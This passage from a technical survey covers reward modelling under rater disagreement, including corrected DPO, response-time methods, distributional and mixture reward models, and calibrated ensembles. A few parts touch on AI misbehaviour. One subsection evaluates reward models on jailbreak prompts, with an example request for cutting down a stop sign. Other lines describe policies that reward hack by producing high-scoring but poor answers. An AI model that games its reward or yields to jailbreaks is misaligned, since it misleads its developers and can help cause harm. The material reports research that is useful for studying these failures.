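A developer may have a more modest aim than recovering average utility, such as finding out whether a split comes from lasting differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous choices leave open. They score a choice of one answer as +1, a choice of the other as −1, and a response that favours neither as 0. Three quantities then describe a pair of answers:

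- μ is the average score over everyone.
- τ is the variance between people in their own average scores, which measures persistent disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that would favour neither answer if raters had that option.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters without a preference toss a fair coin when they must choose. The data then reveal only μ. Any values of τ and α are possible as long as α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

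For an 80–20 split, μ is 0.6, so α can be anything from 0 to 0.4. At 0.4, 60% of responses reflect a preference for the popular answer and the other 40% are coin tosses, split evenly between the two answers. None of the 20% who chose the less popular answer would then have preferred it. An ensemble of reward models fitted to the vote shares would reproduce the split, but would not show whether the cause was a minority view, wavering or indifference.

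Asking the same person to make the same comparison twice reveals τ. In the 80–20 case, two randomly chosen people disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. One person's two choices also disagree 32% of the time if everyone wavers alike, but never disagree if the population consists of two firm camps. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two disagreement rates is always τ/2. This requires a person's two choices to be independent apart from their underlying preference, so raters who remember and repeat their earlier choice would make disagreement between people look more persistent than it is. Letting people choose neither answer reveals α.

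In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tried to sort pairs by whether a model should average out noise, personalise, or ask further questions. Anonymous choices alone did little better than guessing. Only combining repeated questions with the option to abstain reliably identified all three situations, using 512 anonymous labels per pair and up to 64 of each additional kind. Their mathematical guarantee requires far more data, roughly 9,000 repeated judgements for 95% confidence about a single pair in the simulated setting. Existing datasets have only a few raters per pair, so in practice a model would have to pool evidence across many pairs.

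Asking people the same question again still doesn't reveal how strong a firm preference is. In the two populations from the table, everyone would give the same answer both times, so τ is 1 in both. To recover average utility from choices, a method has to assume that people waver more when they care less.

### Linking two choices by the same person

Shirali and colleagues make that assumption and use it to correct DPO. Let Δ_u be the amount by which user type u prefers answer y₂ to y₁, and Δ̄ its average over people. DPO fits one reward gap to the whole population, so it treats the win rate as σ(Δ̄). The true win rate is the average of σ(Δ_u), which differs from σ(Δ̄) because σ is curved.

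A Taylor expansion around Δ̄ gives the size of the difference:

σ(Δ_u) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + σ′(Δ̄)(Δ_u − Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄)(Δ_u − Δ̄)²

Averaging over people removes the middle term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The average squared deviation is the variance V, so

P(y₂ beats y₁) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄) · V

When Δ̄ is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the win rate down towards 50%. DPO incorrectly treats the lower win rate as a sign of a weak average preference. First-order corrected DPO uses the longer formula in the loss, with h in place of Δ̄. Here h is the reward gap that the policy implies. It is the difference inside σ in the ordinary DPO loss, taken as y₂'s term minus y₁'s.

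The correction needs an estimate of V, which anonymous data can't supply. Shirali and colleagues prove this for M-estimators, a broad class of methods that minimise a sum of losses over the data points. When each data point is one anonymous comparison, the overall win rate is the only feature of people's preferences that affects the expected loss. Two populations with the same win rates but different variances therefore lead to the same estimate.

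Knowing that two comparisons came from the same person is enough to get around this. The person can remain anonymous, and the two comparisons can involve different prompts. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the probability that one person makes both of two given choices. They then ask it about the same pair twice. Let J₁ be the predicted probability that the person picks y₂ both times, and J₂ the probability that they pick y₂ and then y₁. Their sum is the ordinary win rate, and J₁ is the average of σ(Δ_u)², so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing by σ′(Δ̄)² converts it approximately into a variance of rewards:

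V ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δ̄)²

The table below shows how well this works. In each row, half the people have one reward gap and half have the other, and the two gaps average 1.

| Reward gaps | True V | True win rate | DPO's formula | Corrected, true V | Corrected, estimated V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 69.0% | 73.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| 3 and −1 | 4 | 61.1% | 73.1% | 54.9% | 59.4% |
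| 5 and −3 | 16 | 52.0% | 73.1% | 0.4% | 46.8% |

The correction is accurate when disagreement is mild, but the Taylor expansion becomes inaccurate when disagreement is severe. With a slightly larger V, the formula would then give a negative probability. Shirali and colleagues guard against this by setting a minimum value for the probability before taking its logarithm. The estimated V also limits the error, because choice probabilities can't vary much when people are nearly certain.

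The only test of the correction was a simulation with 40 answers on a circle. The correction moved the policy from the compromise near 0 to the answers with the highest average reward. Making it stronger than theoretically recommended brought the policy even closer to the best policy. The simulation doesn't show that a language model could learn the joint probabilities accurately from real raters, especially if the data contain few cases of one person judging the same pair twice.

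A ranking of several answers also links one person's choices. The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues likewise found that two-way comparisons can be insufficient when people's types are unknown, and recommended three-way comparisons or other richer feedback.

### A label from every user type

If the developer can identify the user types and get a label from each type on every pair, there is an exact method that uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

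Suppose there are n equally common types who choose independently under the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that type u picks y₂ rather than y₁ are exp(Δ_u). Multiplying these gives the odds that all types pick y₂ rather than all picking y₁, which are exp(Δ₁ + … + Δ_n), or exp(nΔ̄). Among unanimous pairs, y₂ wins with probability σ(nΔ̄), which depends on the individual Δ_u only through their average. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a version of DPO whose loss is −log σ(n · h) when all types pick y₂, −log σ(−n · h) when all pick y₁, and zero when they disagree. This loss is consistent, meaning that with enough data it leads to the policy that is best for the average reward.

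The earlier example of summary length, in which medium narrowly beats short despite its lower average reward, shows how the method works. All three types agree on medium in 2.5% of comparisons and on short in 6.9%, so short wins 73% of the unanimous comparisons and is correctly ranked above medium. But the types disagree on more than 90% of comparisons, and the method discards all of those.

The waste gets worse as types become more numerous or more opposed, so the method learns least from the pairs people disagree on most. Ten types choosing by coin toss would all agree on only 0.2% of pairs, and two types with reward gaps of 5 and −5 would agree on 1.3%.

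Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss must give split votes no influence on the policy if it depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the policy and reference model assign.

The proof uses populations in which one type nearly always picks y₁, another nearly always picks y₂, and their reward gaps cancel out. The average then depends on the remaining types, two of which pick y₂ with probabilities p and q. Almost every vote is split, so training has to rely on split votes. For the loss to be consistent, their combined effect on the policy must be zero whenever the policy already has the right average, for every p and q. This effect equals a common factor times (2p − 1)(2q − 1). That product is zero only when one of the two types chooses at random, so the common factor must be zero, which means that no split vote can have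 any effect. The proof requires at least four types, so it doesn't rule out a better loss for two or three.

A developer who trains a policy directly on comparisons must therefore choose between consistency and efficient use of the data. First-order corrected DPO uses every comparison but is only approximately correct, while the agreement-only loss is correct with unlimited data but may need an enormous dataset in practice. Shirali and colleagues suggest avoiding this choice by training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabelling the data with the result, which requires training and storing more models.

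### The test on simulated length preferences

Shirali and colleagues tested the agreement-only loss on Meta's open-weight language model Llama-3-8B. They used the relabelled helpful-and-harmless data with its three invented length preferences, split into 160,800 training pairs and 17,104 test pairs. For the baseline, which gave the 89.6% reported earlier, one randomly chosen type labelled each pair. For the new method, all three types labelled each pair repeatedly until they agreed on its label.

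| Training | One random type per pair | Agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The figures give the average share, over five training runs, of test pairs that the trained model ranked in the same order as the true average reward. The new method did better in every run, though the improvement for DPO ranged from 1 to nearly 9 percentage points.

The test confirms that agreed labels carry the right signal, but it doesn't account for the extra votes needed to get them. The simulated types voted on each pair until they agreed, so every pair received a label and both methods trained on the same number of pairs. Real raters could not keep voting until they agreed, so a developer would lose most of the contested pairs. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of individual votes.

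Length is a reasonable place to start because real raters often disagree over it, but it is also very easy to simulate. The reward depends on a single number that a model can determine from the text, the rater types are known and equally common, and raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Disputes over safety or taste depend on meaning, and a developer would first have to work out which raters belong to which type. The test also measured only how the models ranked existing answers, not whether people would prefer the new policy's answers.

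### Measuring strength directly

A developer can ask raters for absolute judgements instead of inferring the strength of their preferences from how often they waver. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a 2026 paper, assumes that an answer's worth follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same factor, leaves every win rate unchanged. Asking raters whether an answer is above each of two thresholds fixes the scale. If 84% of judgements put an answer above a lower threshold of 0 and 50% put it above an upper threshold of 1, then r is 1 and s is about 1. This works only if the thresholds mean the same thing to different raters.

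Response time could provide similar information without an extra question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain how people make quick choices. In this model, a person adds up noisy evidence for one answer over another. The total starts at zero and changes at an average rate v, the difference in the person's utility between the first answer and the second. The person picks the first answer if the total reaches b and the second if it reaches −b, so a larger b means more caution. Without the response times, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person picks the first answer with probability σ(2bv).

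Stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. The average decision time is b · tanh(bv)/v, which for b = 1 is 0.76 time units for a preference of 1 unit and 0.33 for a preference of 3 units. Decision times can therefore distinguish the two populations in the table, which choices alone could not. In the first population, people who pick the detailed answer would tend to decide faster, while in the second, people who pick the brief answer would.

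Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that converts each response time into a strength of preference. With b = 1, a choice after 0.2 time units counts as 4 units, a choice after 0.5 counts as 1, and a choice after 2 counts as almost nothing. The sign depends on which answer the person chose. Any single value is unreliable, because a nearly indifferent person may decide quickly. But the expected value is exactly v, so averaging over raters recovers the average utility difference, even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice.

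The formula requires b, which can't be estimated from choices alone because choices depend only on the product bv. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses. Reaching a distant boundary very quickly is improbable whatever the drift, so the frequency of very fast choices shows how far away the boundary is. They prove that if everyone has the same b, the estimates of b and average utility converge to the right values. The result extends to many answers when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

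In simulations with up to 10 million choices, the response-time method's error kept falling as the data grew. The error of a Bradley–Terry model levelled off above zero, even though Echenique and colleagues gave it the true b. They also used an existing dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and used the average of the resulting weights on money and delay as the target. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with this target, against 0.993 to 0.994 for the pooled Bradley–Terry model. Its estimate was roughly 4 degrees from the target direction, instead of 6 or 7. The improvement is small because the pooled model was already close, and a choice with two numerical features is far simpler than a comparison of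 two chatbot answers.

The method relies on the assumption of equal caution. If one rater is hastier than another, the method treats haste as strong feeling. When caution varies, the estimate of b converges to the lowest value in the population instead of a typical one. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating b separately for known groups, which requires some information about the raters after all. Raters who knew about the method could also exaggerate their preferences by clicking quickly.

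Reading time is probably a bigger obstacle for language models. A rater may need more than a minute to read a 350-word answer before weighing it against another, and the standard estimate of b fails if the recorded time includes even a fixed delay. Echenique and colleagues have a correction for a delay that is the same for all raters, but not for one that varies unpredictably. For long answers, they propose adding a feature to the utility model to account for reading difficulty. Nobody can yet test this on the usual preference datasets, because they don't record response times.

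## Reward models that keep disagreement without knowing who disagreed

Even anonymous comparisons can show that people disagree about some answers more than others. A developer can preserve this information by training one reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer, or several reward models whose rankings split in the same proportions as the raters' choices.

### A distribution in place of a score

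Siththaranjan and colleagues took the first route in 2023 with a method they called distributional preference learning. For each answer, their reward model outputs a probability distribution meant to cover the values that different people or criteria would give that answer. In the mean-and-variance version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the answer's spread.

The model treats the worth of answers a and b as two independent draws. The difference between two normal draws is also normal, with mean μ_a − μ_b and variance s_a² + s_b². If a won the comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this difference is positive:

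−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. The table applies the formula to three invented answers.

| Answer | Mean | Spread | Wins against b | Wins against c | First percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 60% | 69% | −3.65 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.2 | – | 96% | 0.03 |
| c | 0 | 0.2 | 4% | – | −0.47 |

We can infer the spread from the win rates. Answer a beats b 60% of the time, and b beats c so heavily that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a would have to beat c about 97% of the time. A large spread explains why a actually beats c only 69% of the time.

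The last column gives each answer's first percentile, which is a cautious way to rank the answers. It is the value that the answer's score exceeds 99% of the time, or μ − 2.33s for a normal distribution. Answer a has the highest mean and wins most of its comparisons with b, but it ranks last by first percentile because some people would find it very bad.

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent two opposed camps. The categorical version of the method instead uses ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and assigns a probability to each. If half of the people love an answer and half hate it, the model can put half of the probability on 1 and half on 0. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the winner's chance of winning:

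−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · w(uᵢ, uⱼ)

The weight w is 1 if a's value uᵢ is higher than b's value uⱼ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 otherwise.

To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r² from regression:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²)

The numerator is the variance of the means across answers, and the second term of the denominator is the average variance within an answer's distribution. A value near 1 means that the text of an answer explains almost all of the variation in worth. For a and b alone, r² is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 2.02), or 0.03, so nearly all of the variation comes from something that isn't in the model's input.

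The spread represents missing context rather than missing data, so it should not shrink as the dataset grows. But it covers every kind of hidden context, including a rater's own inconsistency. The method also can't recover average utility where anonymous comparisons don't determine it. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the learned distributions are accurate. One reason to doubt their accuracy is that the method assumes the utilities of a and b are drawn independently, as if one random person valued a and another valued b, whereas in the data the same person values both.

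### The 2023 test on helpful and harmless labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Because the prompts revealed which criterion applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 and the human raters used the same criterion, they agreed on only 63% of pairs, so the new labels added some noise.

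The mean-and-variance model's r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the combined data. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest r² on the combined data, so both detected the mixture without seeing which criterion produced which label. However, r² can only be compared between datasets under the same model, because 0.53 was the mean-and-variance model's value on the combined data but the categorical model's value on harmlessness labels alone. One possible reason for the categorical model's lower values is that its training included a small bonus for spreading out the probability.

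The researchers then collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. They counted how often each reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score. For ordinary prompts, they also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which answer was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
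|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution helped only when the models ranked answers by the first percentile of their predicted scores. When they ranked answers by the mean, both new models chose the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. With the first percentile, the categorical model made 25 harmful choices, compared with the standard model's 47. The mean-and-variance model made 38, a reduction small enough to be chance.

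One of the prompts asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gives the harmful article a higher mean score than the refusal, but also a larger spread, because such answers do well on helpfulness labels and badly on harmlessness labels. The article's first percentile is therefore lower than the refusal's.

These rates come from reward models built on Llama-2-7B, which is now old and small. The test measured only how the reward models ranked existing answers. Nobody trained a chatbot on the cautious scores to see whether it resisted jailbreaks.

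### Giving the spread a fixed scale

As the previous section explained, comparisons alone do not fix a zero point or unit for the means and spreads, and both could differ from prompt to prompt. This does not affect how answers to the same prompt rank by mean or percentile, but it affects r² when a developer pools many prompts and makes a spread of 2 on one topic hard to compare with a spread of 1 on another.

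In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a normal-distribution model trained on HelpSteer2 produced strongly correlated means and spreads, so the spread added little to the score. The model was about as accurate as a Bradley–Terry model.

The remedy is the pair of threshold judgements described earlier. If shares q₁ and q₂ of judgements place an answer above a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂, then

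s = (t₂ − t₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and μ = t₁ + s · Φ⁻¹(q₁)

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 95% of judgements place an answer above −1 and 5% place it above 1, its mean is 0 and its spread is 0.61. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 1.91. Training adds a second loss for predicting whether an answer falls below both thresholds, between them or above both, rather than calculating the mean and spread separately for each answer. The comparison loss uses soft labels, which are the shares of annotators who preferred each answer.

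Existing datasets rarely contain such threshold judgements, so the researchers generated them with either the Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
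|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Normal distribution, no thresholds | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Normal distribution with thresholds | 78.4% to 82.1% | 79.9% to 83.8% |

The results on PPE-P, another benchmark, were less clear. After training on MultiPref, the version that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

The higher accuracy doesn't prove that fixing the scale helped, because the threshold labels also give the reward model information about which answers a strong judge considers good, and the Bradley–Terry baselines lacked this information. Better evidence comes from a simulation with known means and spreads, in which the two-threshold model recovered both and the comparison-only models did not.

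The labels also don't match the theory, in which each threshold judgement is a fresh draw from the range of human opinion. A fixed reward model always gives the same answer the same label, so its labels don't show how much people disagree. They could set the unit of measurement, but evidence of disagreement still has to come from the vote shares.

The researchers also used the reward models to train a small policy on 20,000 prompts, then scored its answers with UltraRM-13B, a separate reward model. The policies trained with majority labels or with the plain normal model soon got worse, which suggests reward hacking. This happens when a policy produces answers that score well without being good. The policies trained with the two-threshold versions stayed stable. But UltraRM-13B gives only one score per answer, so this test can't show whether the policies better served each of the people who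 disagree.

### Several opinions inside one model

A wide normal distribution can mean that two camps disagree or that everyone is unsure. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *PRISM* (unrelated to the PRISM dataset). Their reward model gives each answer a mixture of normal distributions. Each distribution comes from an expert, a small component on top of a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Disagreement should appear as different means across experts, and uncertainty as a large spread within an expert.

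Training has two stages. In the first, the experts learn from comparisons without labels that assign them roles. The loss is lower if at least some experts predict the rater's choice, and training on that choice changes an expert more if it already predicts the choice well. If raters choose opposite answers in similar situations, one expert can learn one side and another the other.

Spread weakens what an expert learns from surprising choices. For a single expert, the probability that the winner wins is approximately

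σ((μ_w − μ_l) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_w² + s_l²)))

where π is the number 3.14. Suppose an expert scores the loser 2 units above the winner. If both spreads are close to zero, the pull on the score gap has a strength of 0.88. If both are 2, the strength is only 0.36. An expert can therefore keep its own standard when the data contradict it, by becoming less certain. The average spreads that Zhou and colleagues plot are all below 0.45, however, which puts the divisor below 1.2, so the effect on a typical pair must be small.

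In the second stage, the experts stay fixed and a component called a router learns how much weight to give each expert for a given prompt. The router can also take a description of the context as input, and some of its training data include one. It doesn't require information about who made a choice. But if two people send the same prompt with the same context, it weights the experts the same way for both.

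Zhou and colleagues tested the model on HelpSteer2, which rates answers on five attributes, and on RPR, in which the preferred answer depends on a stated criterion such as humour or scientific rigour. The table gives average accuracy across the attributes.

| Reward model | Uses context | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry | No | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Static mixture | No | 76.0% | 78.4% |
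| MiCRo, an earlier mixture with a router | Yes | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| PRISM | Yes | 79.1% | 83.2% |

On RPR, where preferences conflict most, a simple mixture accounts for most of the improvement over a single score. Context adds a few more points, and PRISM's normal distributions add at most about one point over MiCRo. On helpfulness in HelpSteer2, PRISM did worse than both MiCRo and the single Bradley–Terry model, scoring 77.2% compared with 83.2% and 78.4%.

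The experts developed different standards. On RPR, they split into two groups whose rankings were negatively correlated. One expert was best at judging humour and storytelling, and another at rigour and factual accuracy. On HelpSteer2, whose attributes are more compatible, the experts' rankings were positively correlated.

The spreads were about 25% larger on benchmarks that differed from the training data. This supports reading them as uncertainty about unfamiliar answers, which is not what spread means in distributional preference learning. But anonymous comparisons can't establish whether a split comes from groups with firm, opposing preferences or from people who waver between answers, so PRISM relies on its structure and on patterns in the text to separate the two.

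Zhou and colleagues also used PRISM to train three policies. With a single Bradley–Terry reward, the policy's win rate peaked early and then collapsed, while training with the full mixture remained stable. On Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the full mixture raised the score from 4.05 to 6.55 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.1 to 20.2 for Qwen3-4B. Replacing each distribution with a weighted average of the experts' means scored 6.15 and 19.2, so including the spread helped a little.

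### Learning a distribution of any shape

PRISM needs a fixed number of normal distributions, and the categorical model needs fixed values. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a shape for the reward distribution by using a diffusion model, a technique from image generation. The model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, which here are rewards instead of pictures.

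The researchers add a random amount of noise to a known rating of an answer and train a small network to predict the noise. The network also receives a fixed language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce one possible reward. This is repeated from 32 different starting points. If some people would rate the answer very high and others very low, the 32 samples can form two clusters.

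Wang and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 attributes. It averaged 66.2 over six benchmark scores, against 62.3 for ArmoRM, which outputs a single score per attribute, and 64.1 for QRM, which predicts a fixed set of quantiles. The researchers describe the three models as matched in training data and underlying language model. More than half of the lead over ArmoRM came from one benchmark, RMB. URM, which uses a normal distribution, averaged 66.1, so a flexible distribution shape brought no clear gain in accuracy over URM.

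The more relevant test is whether the samples match human disagreement. In a subset of HelpSteer2 with several ratings per answer, 43% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on the five-point scale, and 24% had both low and high ratings. With only a few raters per answer, some of these gaps must be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of ratings, which is roughly how many points the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 for the diffusion model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures.

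The model's samples formed separate clusters for 63% of answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of answers whose ratings were at most one point apart. The clusters therefore contain some information about disagreement, but a developer who used them to detect it would get many false alarms and miss more than a third of the polarised answers.

A second version needs only comparisons. Diffusion training requires numerical targets, which comparisons don't provide, so Wang and colleagues assign 0.5 to every winner and −0.5 to every loser. They add a Bradley–Terry loss to reinforce the order. This version averaged 65.8 on the benchmarks, almost as high as the first. But a slight preference and a strong one receive the same targets, and Wang and colleagues tested only the version trained on ratings against repeated human ratings. The match with human disagreement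 therefore may not carry over to a developer who has only anonymous comparisons.

### Ensembles that match the vote shares

For pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues keep ordinary reward functions with a single score per answer, but use several of them. Each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's predicted share for y₁ over y₂ is the total weight of the functions that score y₁ higher:

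p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)]

Let p\* be the share of annotators who prefer y₁. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p\*)² over prompts and pairs of answers is at most ε. In the earlier example of summary length, three equally common types of annotator prefer short, medium and long summaries respectively. If annotators always choose the summary they value more, three reward functions, each with a weight of one third, reproduce every vote share exactly.

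With m possible answers to one prompt, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are always enough for an exact match, or 46 for ten answers. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding them is NP-hard even when all the true vote shares are available, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

The difficulty is that vote shares restrict one another. Any ranking of three answers satisfies one or two of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a", so in any population the three shares must add up to between 1 and 2. With more answers, these restrictions become extremely complicated. A fast method of checking them all would also solve the classic hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

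An approximate match needs few reward functions. If we draw k annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k, the share of them who prefer y₁ varies around the population's share p\* with variance p\*(1 − p\*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected calibration error is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one possible draw has an error no larger than the average. So 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the error within ε. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough, and 100 are enough for 5 points.

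These numbers don't depend on how many annotators or prompts there are. But the proof only shows that a small ensemble exists. It starts from the annotators' complete reward functions, which nobody knows.

Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble in stages. They train the first reward model on soft labels, so a 3–1 vote has a target of 0.75. They then calculate the ensemble's remaining error on every pair and train the next model to predict it. After adding the new model, they readjust all the weights and repeat.

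Suppose 70% of raters prefer y₁ and the first model scores it higher. The ensemble then predicts 100%, leaving an error of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The next model's output lies between 0 and 1, so training pushes it towards 0, which means scoring y₂ higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the two models match the vote. However, a pair with no remaining error also has a target of 0, which would train the next model to score y₂ higher there too. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel this effect.

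The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM contains 263,256 pairs, with votes from ten reward models instead of people. The researchers compared each ensemble with the best possible deterministic reward, which always predicts 100% support for the majority's choice. Its squared error is 0.0625 on a 3–1 vote, where actual support is 75%, and 0.25 on an even split. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower average error than this reward on new prompts in all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

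This limit applies to a single reward function when any score gap counts as a 100% vote for the higher-scoring response. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model turns the gap into a probability, so it can predict a 75% vote with a gap of 1.1. Beating the limit therefore shows that a few functions represent split votes better than one all-or-nothing function does, but not that they predict votes better than one Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. The main advantage of an ensemble is that a developer can train a separate policy on each of its functions.

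To check that the functions differed, Halpern and colleagues used each one to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed noticeably, and were most alike for Reddit TL;DR, where raters also agree most. In the examples they print, the selected answers differ mainly in tone and detail. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, all five functions shown selected cautious, neutral answers, some emphasising the Bible's value to believers and others the historical evidence. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that length and format cause more disagreement than moral questions do, but the answers may also have been similar because they all came from one language model.

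The functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations produce the same vote shares. The shares for pairs don't even determine how many people like each answer best. Suppose half of a population ranks short summaries first, medium second and long last, and the other half has the reverse order. Every pair splits 50–50, and medium is nobody's favourite. If instead half ranks them medium, short, long and the other half long, short, medium, every pair still splits 50–50, but medium is the favourite of half the people.

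An ensemble could also match the votes overall while including a function that most people would find repellent. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing too much accuracy. But the guarantee is loose. Even for an ensemble with a typical error of 1 percentage point, one version lets the developer remove up to a quarter of the total weight, which could shift a vote share by 25 points. A rule based on how often a function disagrees with the population also can't distinguish an abhorrent view from an ordinary minority one, such as the poorer students' interest in the Pell Grant.

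### Using the spread

A developer can start by reading the answers with the largest spreads, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend. Some of those spreads will come from unclear instructions, which the developer can fix before collecting more data. The order of the spreads matters more here than their exact sizes. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models predicted higher variance for texts that divided raters more, but their predictions bunched in the middle and underestimated the strongest disagreements. Models that predicted the full distribution of ratings often ordered the texts better than models that predicted only the variance.

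A large spread can come from inconsistent raters as well as from people with firm, opposing views. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each rater's judgements varied within a theme with how much random answers would vary. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied smoothly across raters, with no separate group of careless ones. Removing a few people would therefore not make the spread a clean measure of disagreement.

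A developer can use the spread of a reward model's samples to decide when it should decline to choose between responses. Wang and colleagues let their reward model skip the 30% of decisions where its samples overlapped most. Accuracy on the remaining helpfulness comparisons in RMB rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. On five tests of factual and technical correctness, the average gain was 2.8 percentage points. A developer could send the skipped cases to human reviewers.

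When choosing an answer, the system can subtract part of the spread from the mean. The benefit varies widely. It was large for the categorical model on jailbreaks. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also reports better answers when selecting by lower percentiles. For the diffusion model, subtracting 0.4 times the spread improved the choice among several answers by less than half a percentage point in every test.

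This caution penalises disagreement whatever its cause. In the Pell Grant example, the advice has a mean worth of 3.2 units and a spread of 8.4, so its first percentile under a normal distribution is about −16. A cautious reward model would reject the advice even if it had learned the mean and spread perfectly. Ranking by a low percentile makes sense when the worst outcome is serious harm, but it makes much less sense when the worst outcome is a slightly less useful answer.

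Percentiles and adjusted means also reduce the distribution to one number before the policy learns from it, a limitation Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their own training. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more broadly that methods designed for diverse preferences can still fail to be pluralistic if they reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

An ensemble can avoid this by producing several policies, which Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use. First, the system can run every policy and either show the user all the answers or merge them into one statement. This suits open-ended advice but takes several times as much computation. Second, it can pick a policy at random according to the weights, which keeps stories and images varied across many requests. On a question such as how to become a serial killer, random choice would sometimes give the harmful answer, and Halpern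 and colleagues recommend a neutral answer or a refusal for highly sensitive requests. Third, the system can choose the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated. This method requires some information about the user, although training the ensemble requires none about the raters.

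## Reward models for groups and for individual people

A spread of scores can show that people disagree about an answer, but not whether a particular person would favour it. To learn that, a reward model needs information about where each comparison came from, such as the criterion the rater applied or the rater's other choices.

### What knowing the source is worth

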